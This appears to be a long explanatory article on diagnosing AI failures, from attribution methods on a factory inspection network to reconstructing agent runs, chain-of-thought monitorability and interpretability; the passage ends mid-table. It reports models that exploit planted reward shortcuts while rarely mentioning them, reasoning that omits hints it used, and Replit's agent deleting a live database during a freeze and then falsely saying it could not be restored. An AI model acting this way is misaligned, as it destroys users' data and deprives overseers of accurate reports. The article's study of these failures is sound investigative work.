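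The investigators could still find out what might have saved her. The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving the car. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with that system on, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

### Two thousand good tablets in the bin

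A factory can experiment far more freely than a crash investigator can. One morning, the invented factory's network rejects 2,300 tablets from a batch of 20,000, when it would normally reject about 300. The operator rechecks the rejected tablets and finds that about 2,200 are good.

The technician checks the equipment first, because those checks are easy and a fault there would make studying the network a waste of time. The camera's exposure and the lamps' current are normal. The cropping program is the same version as the day before, and the limit is still 0.5. The *checksum* of the weights is also unchanged. This is a short code computed from the weights file, and it would almost certainly differ if anyone had changed a single number. The log of average brightness shows nothing unusual.

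Such checks can rule out only causes that the factory measures. The lighting is in fact at fault, but this log can't show it. A cleaner has refitted a lamp's diffuser, the frosted panel that softens the light, at a slight angle, so each tablet now has a small white reflection near its upper edge. If the reflection raises 200 pixels from 150 to 255, the average brightness over 40,000 pixels rises by only about half a unit.

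Next she replays a case by running the stored picture of a good tablet that scored 0.80 through the same cropping program and weights. It scores 0.80 again. A score of 0.10 would have suggested faults in the software or processors on the line, where Anthropic's engineers eventually found theirs. She also replays some of last week's pictures and gets last week's scores, so she can look for the cause in what is new about today's pictures.

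A single picture has thousands of details, most of them irrelevant, so the technician sorts all the wrongly rejected tablets by time and machine. Nearly all the extra rejects came after 10:40, when the line restarted after cleaning, and nearly all came from the second of the factory's two coating drums. She puts the pictures of these rejects side by side and sees the white reflection in every one.

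Apparently the network rejects a tablet only when it has both the glare and a rough coat. Tablets from the first drum, which leaves a smoother coat, still passed after 10:40 despite having the same glare. The second drum's coat is slightly rough, though within specification, and the network passed those tablets too until the glare appeared at 10:40. If she had looked only at the rejects, she would have blamed the glare alone.

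She tests this by editing the stored picture that scored 0.80. Painting out the reflection lowers the score to 0.20. Smoothing the coat but leaving the reflection lowers it to 0.30. With both edits, the score is 0.10.

| | Smooth coat | Rough coat |
|---|---|---|
| No glare | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Glare | 0.30 | 0.80 |

Changing one feature at a time is the right method, but the result depends on the starting point. Removing the glare from the rejected tablet lowers its score by 0.60, while adding glare to a smooth tablet raises its score by only 0.20. She needs all four scores to see how glare affects the result.

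A painted patch also adds edges to the image, and the network may react to them. As a control, she paints a patch of the same size where the tablet has no reflection, and the score stays close to 0.80.

### Dividing the score between glare and texture

A technician can test every combination of two suspected causes by hand, but twenty causes have more than a million combinations. *Feature attribution* is a family of methods that assign each part of the input a share of the output. One popular version uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings among its members.

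In the table above, the score rises from 0.10 with neither feature to 0.80 with both, so there is 0.70 to divide. The method adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with the rise it causes:

| Order | Credit to glare | Credit to rough texture |
|---|---|---|
| Glare first | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 |
| Texture first | 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 | 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10 |
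| Average | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Glare therefore receives 0.40 and texture 0.30, which add up to the full 0.70. For any number of features *n*, the share of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all features, *S* is any group of features without feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when only the features in *S* are present. The term in brackets is how much the score rises when *i* joins *S*. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*, which is one half for each case in the example.

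The two shares don't show the interaction between glare and texture, which is the most important fact about this batch. Alone, glare adds 0.20 and texture adds 0.10, so if they acted independently, a tablet with both would score 0.40 and pass. The other 0.40 appears only when they occur together, and the method splits it equally between them. A different network could give scores of 0.50 with glare alone, 0.40 with texture alone and 0.80 with both. It would have no interaction, yet its Shapley values would also be 0.40 and 0.30.

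This can mislead someone choosing a repair. If the technician subtracts texture's share from the score, she will expect a smooth tablet with glare to score 0.50, right at the limit, when its true score is 0.30. She may then decide that a smoother coating wouldn't be enough. Some software can report the joint effect of each pair of features separately, but only if the user asks.

The method also needs a definition of an "absent" feature. The technician can picture a tablet without glare, but many features have no obvious neutral value, and the shares depend on which value is chosen. For large inputs, the software can't try every combination, so it samples them or uses shortcuts that suit a particular kind of model.

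Even accurate attributions can be useless if they refer to inputs that mean nothing to a person. Hofmann, Bründl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards transparent and data-driven fault detection in manufacturing*, studied crimping, in which a press squeezes a metal terminal onto a wire. The usual monitors compare the force curve from each stroke with limits set by an expert, so an operator can see which part of the curve went out of bounds. Hofmann and colleagues trained a model on the whole curve, and it classified crimps as sound or as one of two kinds of defect with 95.9% accuracy. In their example of a standard Shapley chart, the nine most important points on the curve each received 0.01 to 0.02, while the other 491 points together received 0.66. They therefore translated the attributions into features of the curve that operators recognise, and checked them by altering the data to see how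 the model's output changed.

*LIME*, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many copies of the input with parts hidden at random, runs each copy through the model, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In its best-known demonstration, LIME showed that an image classifier was recognising wolves by the snow behind them. But a weighted sum has no term for an interaction. Fitted to the technician's four scores, all counted equally, it would again give glare 0.40 and texture 0.30, and it would predict 0.70 for the tablet that scored 0.80.

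For pictures, the result is usually a heat map. Grad-CAM, a common method, estimates how the score would respond to small changes in one of the network's last layers and colours the regions that raise the score. RISE hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and colours the parts that were visible when the score was high. Either method might highlight the reflection on the technician's tablet, but the rough coat covers the whole tablet, so a heat map would have trouble showing that the coat mattered.

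### From a suspect to a confirmed cause

The technician knows what raises the score but not why the network reacts that way, so she searches the 50,000 training pictures for bright spots on rough coats and finds 400. Inspectors had labelled 380 of those tablets defective because damp powder had raised shiny blisters under the coating. The network may have learned to reject tablets with a shiny spot on a rough surface. That rule would catch blisters, but it would also reject good tablets when a lamp makes them look the same.

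Software based on *influence functions* can help with such a search by estimating how much each training picture affected the network's result for a given case and ranking the pictures accordingly. She could check the highest-ranked pictures first, but the blister explanation would remain a guess. To test it properly, the engineers would have to retrain the network without those pictures. Retraining could change the results for other reasons, so they would need to train several networks with the pictures and several without, then compare the two groups.

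She can test the diffuser much more easily. She takes 200 good smooth tablets and 200 good rough ones and runs all of them with the diffuser straight, then tilted, then straight again. In both straight runs, two or three tablets of each kind are rejected. In the tilted run, 189 rough tablets are rejected, but still only three smooth ones.

Restoring the fault is the step a busy factory is most likely to skip. If she had only straightened the diffuser and watched the rejects fall, the improvement could have come from another change at the same time, such as the second drum running out of tablets. She ruled this out by using the same tablets throughout and bringing the problem back on purpose.

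The factory can now refit the diffuser and add a check for small bright spots to its monitoring. It could also add pictures of good rough tablets with glare and retrain the network, but then it would have to test the new network from the beginning. The first repair is cheaper, but it leaves the network sensitive to bright spots, so another one could cause the same error later.

### Attributions that led to a real cause

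Attributions have helped to find real production faults. *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality* (Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel, 2022) describes a study with Hitachi ABB, a maker of high-power semiconductors. The company wanted to know why some batches of a transistor chip had a low yield (the share of chips that meet the specification). It had 3,614 measurements from 200 production processes for each of 1,197 batches.

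Simple statistics suggested only one possible cause, since just one measurement had a correlation with yield above 0.25. Senoner and colleagues trained a model made of many decision trees to predict the yield, then used SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, to divide each prediction among the measurements. A shortcut for this kind of model let an office laptop do the calculation for the whole training set in about a second. The two processes that stood out were an implantation step, which included the measurement with the correlation above 0.25, and an etching step, whose most important measurement had a correlation with yield of only 0.09.

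Engineers couldn't adjust those measurements directly, but they could choose which machine handled each step, and the attributions differed sharply between machines. The company then ran an experiment. It split a new batch of 24 wafers into four groups of six and treated them identically except at the two steps. Yield here is on a scale from 0 to 100, which the company used to hide its real figures:

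| | Worst etching machine | Best etching machine |
|---|---|---|
| Worst implantation machine | 38.2 | 85.7 |
| Best implantation machine | 50.6 | 86.0 |

Both changes helped, but their benefits overlapped. Changing the implantation machine added 12.4 points by itself, but only 0.3 points once the company had also changed the etching machine. With six wafers per group, a 0.3-point difference could easily be due to chance.

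The model had ranked implantation as the more important process, but etching made far more difference in the experiment. Senoner and colleagues explain that the ranking averages over all past batches, and the company had used the poor implantation machines more often than the poor etching ones. This kind of attribution shows which processes account for past variation in the model's predictions, but those may not be the processes where a repair would help most.

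The large gain also comes from comparing the worst machines with the best. Together, the two changes reduced yield loss by 21.7% relative to the average of past batches. The company later used the method on another chip, where the loss fell by 51.3%. These are good results for one manufacturer, and the experiment makes them believable because, if the attributions had picked the wrong machines, the error would have shown up in the wafers.

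### Shortcuts that nobody was looking for

Hitachi ABB had named measurements and could test suspected causes on real wafers. An engineer with an image model may have neither advantage, and may not know that anything is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations in that situation (*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, 2022). They planted a shortcut in the training pictures of one class, much as yellow light marked the defective tablets in the earlier example. The pictures were X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. The shortcut was a hospital tag, stripes or a slight blur in the background.

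To test whether a model relied on a shortcut, the researchers added the shortcut to pictures that the model had put in another class and counted how many switched to the class with the shortcut. They called a model "spurious" if more than 85% switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% switched for each of the three shortcuts. They could then check what various explanations revealed about models whose faults they already knew.

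Feature attributions could detect a visible shortcut if the user knew to look for it, and so could a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user names. They worked less well when the shortcut was a blur. None of the methods, including one that ranked training pictures by influence, could reliably show that the model was faulty when the user didn't know the shortcut and had only ordinary pictures without it. The attributions also falsely suggested that a normal model relied on a shortcut.

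Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether a dog-breed model was fit for use. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned about possible shortcuts. Among those who had been warned, only the concept method helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

Another paper from the same year, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), proposed a way to compare how well explanations of any kind detect shortcuts that the user doesn't know about, and concluded more hopefully that some may be effective. The two papers differ on how often the methods work, but neither justifies treating a heat map that shows no shortcut as proof that the model has none.

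An audit from May 2026 has newer figures from an industrial task. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* trained four kinds of image network to recognise defect patterns on semiconductor wafers, using about 173,000 labelled wafer maps. It then tested the networks' heat maps by *deletion*, which blanks out the pixels that a heat map ranks highest, a few at a time, and tracks the model's probability for its original answer. If the heat map has picked out the pixels that matter, the probability drops quickly. The deletion score is the average probability over the whole process, so lower is better.

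| Heat-map method | Networks | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Three of the four | 0.432 to 0.525 |
| Attention Rollout | The fourth | 0.211 |
| RISE | All four | About 0.1 |

Attention Rollout traces how a transformer, one type of network, passes information between patches of the picture. It produced better maps than Grad-CAM, although the network it explained was the least accurate of the four. A firm that picks its most accurate network and pairs it with the most familiar heat-map method may therefore get a poor explanation.

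Some of the Grad-CAM maps were worse than the scores suggest. For one network, which had a balanced accuracy of 90%, the map showed nearly the same blob in the upper-left corner of every wafer. A blob that stays in one place can't explain why the network classified two wafers differently. The correlation between the maps and the true position of the defects was practically zero for this network (0.037) and for another (0.015), though that alone wouldn't prove the maps wrong, since a network can rely on something other than the defect.

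RISE did best, but it had an advantage, because it makes its maps by blanking out parts of the picture and the deletion test blanks out pixels in the same way. It needed 4,000 masked copies of each picture, which is acceptable for investigating a failure but slow for a production line. When the audit blurred the pixels instead of blanking them, the ranking of the networks reversed. The technician faces the same choice between painting over a reflection and blurring it, so she should try both and distrust any conclusion that depends on the choice.

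A factory can adapt the method of Adebayo and colleagues to check an explanation tool before relying on it. The engineers add a small grey dot to the corner of every defective training picture, train a spare network on the result, and confirm that it rejects good pictures when the dot is added. They then use the tool to make heat maps of pictures with the dot. If the tool doesn't highlight the dot, it has missed a shortcut that they know is there. They should also map the same pictures with the ordinary network, which was trained without the dot. If the tool highlights the dot there too, it is probably marking whatever stands out in the picture.

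## Reconstructing what a language model or agent did

When the tilted diffuser made the inspection network reject about 2,000 good tablets, the factory's agent drafted a deviation report that wrongly blamed the second coating drum. The report also said that nobody had cleaned the line before the rejects rose, but a cleaner had worked on the lamps at 10:15, and the line restarted at 10:40.

The agent took 40 steps to write the report, and the software that runs it logged them all. An engineer can find a suspicious one in a few minutes. At step 12 the agent searched the cleaning log for entries from 11:00 onwards and found none, and at step 32 it wrote that no cleaning had taken place. None of the steps in between looks odd by itself. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later.

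The log records every action. It contains the text the model had received by step 12 and the command it then produced, but no readable rule connecting the two, so it doesn't show why the search started at 11:00. Each of the 40 outputs in the log is as opaque as the inspection network's 0.83.

### What to keep

For each run of the agent, the factory should keep the following, timed by the same clock as the line's other records:

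| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| All instructions, including standing ones that users never see | What people had told the agent to do |
| Copies of the documents it retrieved | What the model had to work with, even if somebody has edited the originals since |
| Every tool call and its result | What the agent did and what came back |
| The *stated reasoning*, the text in which the model sets out its steps before acting | What the model wrote about its reasons |
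| The versions of the model and of the software around it | Which system produced the run |
| The sampling settings | How far chance affected the choice of words |
| The files and databases as they stood at the start | Whether engineers can set up the same situation again |
| Approvals and edits by people | Whether a person changed the outcome |

Some vendors supply only a summary of the stated reasoning, so the factory should find out what it will get before signing the contract. The software around the agent should write the log, because an agent's own summary of a run would itself need checking.

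### The same request, a different answer

When the technician replayed the tablet that scored 0.80, a different score would have pointed to a fault in the software or processors. A different result from rerunning the agent is much weaker evidence of a fault, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

The probability of each possible token comes from a score that the model gives it:

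$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token *i*, $p_i$ is its probability, and $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. Suppose the start hour at step 12 could be "10", with a score of 6.6, or "11", with a score of 2.0, and no other token has a realistic chance. At a temperature of 1, the software picks "11" in 1% of runs. At 2, it picks "11" in about 9% of runs, and at 0.5, in about one run in 10,000. If the error occurs in 1% of runs, the engineers need 299 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it again.

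Even at a temperature of 0, when the software always takes the token with the highest score, the same prompt can produce different outputs because the scores can vary slightly. Computers round their results to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the total. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100, then another 0.4, it gets 100, because each sum rounds back down. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one the software picks, and every later token depends on that choice.

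Horace He and colleagues measured this effect by asking a model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. They received 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. Either is acceptable in a biography, but a small difference in wording may lead an agent to run a different search. When the researchers altered the arithmetic and repeated the test, all 1,000 answers were identical.

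The factory can't change its vendor's arithmetic, so its engineers will seldom reproduce a run exactly. They have to compare rates instead. For example, they can replay the run ten times before changing one document and ten times after, and count how many replays in each set start the search at 11:00.

### Setting up the same situation

A replay also needs the agent's surroundings as they were during the original run. A search of the cleaning log that found nothing in the morning may find something in the afternoon, because somebody has added entries since.

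Even a saved copy may be incomplete. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved a test environment at 24 points and restarted it from each copy. Some of its tools failed at random, as real tools do. They replaced the language model with a fixed procedure to remove it as a source of variation. When tools failed 5% of the time, the restarted runs diverged from the original in 9 of the 24 cases. When tools failed 20% of the time, they diverged in 20 of the 24.

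The copies had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Checksums did not reveal the omission, and runs restarted from the same copy agreed with one another every time. Once the researchers saved the position as well, every restarted run matched the original. The task's final result had been the same throughout, so checking only the result would have missed the problem. The factory should therefore compare a few unchanged replays with the original run, step by step, before it draws conclusions from replays it has altered.

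### The step that decided the outcome

A failed run may contain several mistakes, some harmless. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would turn failure into success. An engineer can test a step by restoring the situation just before it, correcting the action and letting the agent continue.

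Long runs fail often even when each step is reliable. If each of 40 steps independently goes right 99% of the time, all of them go right in only about 67% of runs (0.99⁴⁰), so about one run in three contains a wrong step. Testing every step with ten replays takes 400 replays, or more than 33 hours at five minutes each.

One replay per step would be cheaper, but a replay can fail for a new reason or succeed by luck. Suppose the agent slipped by chance at step 12, and only there, and never looked at the cleaning log again. If the engineer restarts the run after each of three steps, first leaving the step as it was and then correcting it, she should see roughly these numbers of good reports in ten replays:

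| Step tested | Left as it was | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 5: looking up the batch number, which the agent did correctly | 7 | 7 |
| 12: searching the cleaning log from 11:00 | 0 | 7 or 8 |
| 32: writing that no cleaning took place | 0 | 9 |

Replays from step 5 mostly succeed because the agent redoes step 12 and is unlikely to repeat its mistake there. If the engineer ran only the corrected replays, she might blame step 5, where nothing went wrong. Running unchanged replays as well prevents this but doubles the number of replays. Correcting step 32 also fixes the report, which is why the definition specifies the earliest such step.

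If the failure came from a random error, unchanged replays alone can help locate the step where it happened. If ten replays from after step 20 all fail, the error probably came at step 20 or earlier. If most replays from after step 10 succeed, it came after step 10. Halving the range each time takes about six tests, or 60 runs.

Halving won't work if the agent searches from 11:00 in nearly every replay, because the replays then fail however early they start. Something in the instructions or documents is then probably causing the mistake, and tomorrow's report may contain it too.

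To find out what in an agent's history caused a failure, an engineer can change one part of the history and replay from the same point. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in the history should have evidence of this kind, or use a method that has been checked against it. Their suggested changes include repairing an earlier error, inserting a new one, replacing text with neutral text of the same length, and attributing the same words to a different source. On attribution, they cite *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), in which models were 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to explicitly correct a wrong claim when the same words appeared to come from a user, a tool or a memory instead of the model's own thoughts.

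Correcting the transcript isn't enough if the agent's mistake also changed files. *ChainSWE* (2026) found that coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when the agents inherited the code as earlier repairs had left it. An engineer who corrects the transcript but leaves the damaged files in place is testing a situation that could never have occurred.

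### Finding the step by reading the transcript

Because replays are expensive, researchers have also asked language models to read the transcript and name the decisive error. Zhang and colleagues built a test for this, Who&When, from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log. The researchers then tried giving a model the whole log at once, showing it the log one step at a time until it found the error, and having it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

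Random guessing can do better than that on short logs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports 19.1% accuracy for guessing the step in the 126 logs from automatically generated systems, compared with 15.9% to 17.8% for the three methods. These logs average only 8.7 steps, according to *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026). The other 58 logs, from a hand-built system, average 51.6 steps.

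Several newer methods reconstruct how information passed from one step to another. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model draws a graph of which steps used which earlier results, marks suspicious steps, and traces where each problem came from and what it affected. In one example, an agent retrieves a correct table of films, but a second agent overlooks one of them, so the final answer is five instead of six. The method attributes the error to the second agent, as the experts did.

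| Source | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | The 58 hand-built ones | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | The 126 generated ones | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Deng and colleagues, 2026 | All 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Over all 184 logs, the step accuracy of Liao and colleagues works out at about 45%. The two teams used different language models, so the table can't be used to tell which method is better. But when Deng and colleagues gave their model each log whole, it found only 17.9% of the steps, so most of their gain came from the method rather than a newer model. Luo and colleagues trace the handovers between agents back from the final result. In their four main comparisons, this was slightly more accurate than the best earlier method and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens.

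Even the 52.7% figure measures only agreement with experts, who judged what a correction would have done without running it. Experts can reasonably disagree, so *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts several perspectives on the same failure.

Scores are much higher for errors that researchers have planted. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failures, each made by replaying a successful run exactly up to some point and then inserting one error, so the right answer is known in advance. Deng and colleagues found the step containing the error in 80.3% of a sample of 300. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) reached 90.9% on the 6,257 failures with text logs. But on 218 natural failures, their method found the step only 27.1% of the time.

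One reason may be that planted errors are recognisable. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier to score each step without seeing any other step. It found the planted error in all 311 logs from one system, an agent that plays text games. In 310 of those logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error. Language models trained on these logs scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao filled in reasonable text after the error. The models had learned to use the point where the reasoning stopped as a shortcut, much like the yellow light in the tablet pictures.

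A firm should therefore ask the vendor of such a tool how it performs on natural failures. The tool can still help draw up a shortlist. If it names three possible errors and the decisive one is among them, testing all three with and without corrections takes 60 runs, compared with 800 for the whole log.

### What the model writes about its reasons

In its stated reasoning before step 12, the agent wrote that rejects rise in the 11:00 row of the hourly summary, so the search should start at 11:00. This is a plausible explanation, because the row labelled 11:00 covers the hour *up to* 11:00, and the agent could easily have misread it. But the model produced that text token by token, like the rest of its output, and the text may leave out whatever actually determined where the search started.

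*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. Researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. There were six kinds of hint, including a suggestion from the user and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its stated reasoning mentioned using the hint. Claude's did in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%. For hints that involved something improper, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 20% and 29%.

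The explanations that left out the hint were, on average, longer than the honest ones. In another part of the study, researchers trained models in settings where a planted shortcut earned the full reward. The models learned to use the shortcut on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Researchers disagree about whether stated reasoning is unfaithful when it leaves out a hint the model was given. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) uses a similar test, in which the hint is a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer, and argues that stated reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It may report some of the real considerations and leave out another. An investigator can still be misled, since the missing consideration may be the one she needs. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes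 research that distinguishes the faithfulness of stated reasoning from its *monitorability*, meaning whether a reader could notice a problem. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor if it omits key factors.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's written reasoning is still worth reading. A language model can do only a limited amount of calculation before each token, so on hard tasks it has to write down intermediate results, which people can also read, and use them in later steps. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't need to. The paper presents monitoring as an extra safeguard that will miss some things and that developers could lose. Training that rewards only right answers could make the text less readable, training the text to look good could teach a model to hide things, and future models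 might reason in numbers without writing anything.

This argument fits the results of the hint tests fairly well. A model can copy a professor's suggested answer without writing out any working, but it is much less likely to reconcile a batch record with three machine logs without doing so. Choosing between 10:00 and 11:00 needs little working, so the engineer should be cautious about the reason the model gives for its choice.

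In September 2026 OpenAI said its newest model had become harder to monitor through its stated reasoning. A firm that relies on stated reasoning should therefore retest it whenever the vendor changes the model, for example by planting a hint in an old case and checking whether the agent's reasoning mentions it.

The engineer can test the reason given at step 12 without examining the calculations inside the model. She changes the label in the stored summary from "11:00" to "10:00 to 11:00" and replays the step ten times with each label. If the search starts at 11:00 in all ten replays with the old label but in only one with the new label, the label was a cause, and the factory can correct it in every future summary. If the results are the same with both labels, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

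Conclusions about an agent's motive need the same caution. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated OpenAI's agents in August 2026, it examined their recorded reasoning and collaboration as well as their actions, and it hedged its conclusion.

### A deleted database

An agent's account of its own actions is even weaker evidence when it comes after the event. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He reported on X that the agent had deleted the application's live database during a freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. The database held records of about 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database.

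Lemkin also published screenshots of the agent's answers to his questions. The agent wrote that it had run a database command without permission, that it had panicked when it saw empty query results, and that he couldn't restore the data.

A log can show whether and when the agent ran the command, and what the database contained afterwards. The claim that the data could not be restored was also easy to test, and Lemkin disproved it by running the rollback successfully. But no log entry could confirm that the agent had panicked. The model wrote that afterwards, in a conversation with an upset user, and a person would say something similar after such a mistake. In ITPro, Janet Bastiman cautions against treating terms such as "deception" as evidence of human motives and recommends looking at observable behaviour, including whether outputs diverge from the stated reasoning.

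Replit could act without knowing why the agent had failed. The agent had been able to write to the production database, and only Lemkin's instructions restricted it. Masad said that the company had begun to separate development databases from production ones automatically. This protects the production data whether the agent misread an instruction, lost track of it or failed for some other reason.

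The tablet factory can also ask its agent for statements that people can check, instead of a fluent story. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses faults in computer services and has to list its evidence, the rival explanations, any contradictions and the checks still to be done. On 66 real incidents, it scored 57.7 for diagnosis quality, compared with 51.0 for a version without this record. It reached a conclusion in 62 cases, compared with 65 for the other version, because it sometimes left a case open when the evidence conflicted.

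That format would have required the agent's report on the rejected tablets to cite the search behind its statement that no cleaning took place. The engineer approving it could have seen the 11:00 start time, compared it with the restart at 10:40 and sent the report back.

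## Looking inside the model for the cause

The engineer could change the label "11:00" in the hourly summary and replay step 12 to find out whether the label led the agent to search the wrong hours. She still wouldn't know what the model had computed between reading the label and choosing a start time. Researchers in *interpretability* try to find this out by recording the numbers inside a model as it runs, working out what some of them stand for, and changing them to see what happens to the output. They need the model's weights, and even then they succeed only some of the time.

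### Activations and features

A model's *activations* are the values it computes during a run. The first layer of the factory's inspection network has 100 neurons, so it produces 100 activations for each picture. The network uses the same weights for every tablet, but its activations change with the picture.

An investigator would like to find one neuron for cracks and another for glare, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, give a likely reason: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore look for *features*, patterns of activations that seem to stand for something. (In the Shapley calculation a feature was part of the input, such as the glare on a tablet. Here it is a pattern inside the model.)

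A *probe* looks for a feature that somebody has already thought of. Suppose the technician wants to know whether the inspection network registers glare. She runs 400 stored pictures through it, half of them with glare, and records the 100 activations for each. She then fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups:

$$s = b + \sum_{i=1}^{100} u_i a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron *i*, and $u_i$ and $b$ are the fitted numbers. The probe reports glare when $s$ is above zero. If it also works on pictures she didn't use for fitting, the activations contain information about glare.

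The network may still not use that information. To find out, she could run it on the picture that scored 0.80, remove the glare pattern from the activations and let the network finish the calculation. Painting out the reflection had lowered the score to 0.20. If removing the glare pattern lowers it by about as much, she has good evidence that the pattern contributes to the rejection.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild a model's activations by adding up a few patterns, called features, from a very large stock. People then name each feature by looking at the examples in which it is most active, and the name may be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues at first thought that one feature stood for sums ending in 5, but it stood for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. They were able to correct the mistake by plotting the feature's response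 to all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Nobody can list every possible cracked tablet or deviation report, so the names of features for those can't be checked as completely.

### Tracing one answer through the model

A list of features doesn't show how they produce an output. To find the connections, Ameisen and colleagues use a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a *cross-layer transcoder*. It learns to do part of the model's calculation itself, predicting what the neurons in each layer will put out, with features in their place. Its training balances accuracy against simplicity:

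$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{penalty for active features})$$

In this formula, $y^{\ell}$ is the actual output of the neurons in layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the transcoder's prediction, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the transcoder could use thousands of features at once, too many for anyone to follow. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

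Replacing the model's neurons with the transcoder produces a substitute model that people can partly read. Software then draws an *attribution graph* for one prompt and one token of the answer. Arrows link the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. The strength of each arrow is the activity of the feature it starts from multiplied by a connecting weight. The full graph can have millions of arrows, so the software keeps only the most influential parts. Researchers group similar features by hand.

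Because the graph describes the substitute, it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Researchers test it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capital cities to produce "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a memorised link from Dallas to Austin, but that link alone couldn't have produced "Sacramento".

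They did the same with a medical question. A woman 30 weeks pregnant had high blood pressure and pain under the ribs, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose visual disturbances, a warning sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy. The prompt never named the condition, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, which would fit a bile duct disorder instead. This was a textbook case, but an engineer investigating a failed diagnosis would want the same thing, an intermediate conclusion that she can change to see what depends on it.

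### How a model added 36 and 59

The researchers also asked Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it correctly answered 95. In the attribution graph, one group of features estimated the size of the answer, at somewhere near 92. Another group worked on the last digits, and a feature that responds to a 6 and a 9 led to one for sums ending in 5. Together, these results pointed to 95. The graph did not contain the procedure children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

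A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how two partial answers can settle on the right one. Suppose the feature for "near 92" has an activity of 3 and the feature for "ends in 5" has an activity of 2. Each multiplies its activity by its weight for a candidate answer:

| Candidate answer | From "near 92" | From "ends in 5" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
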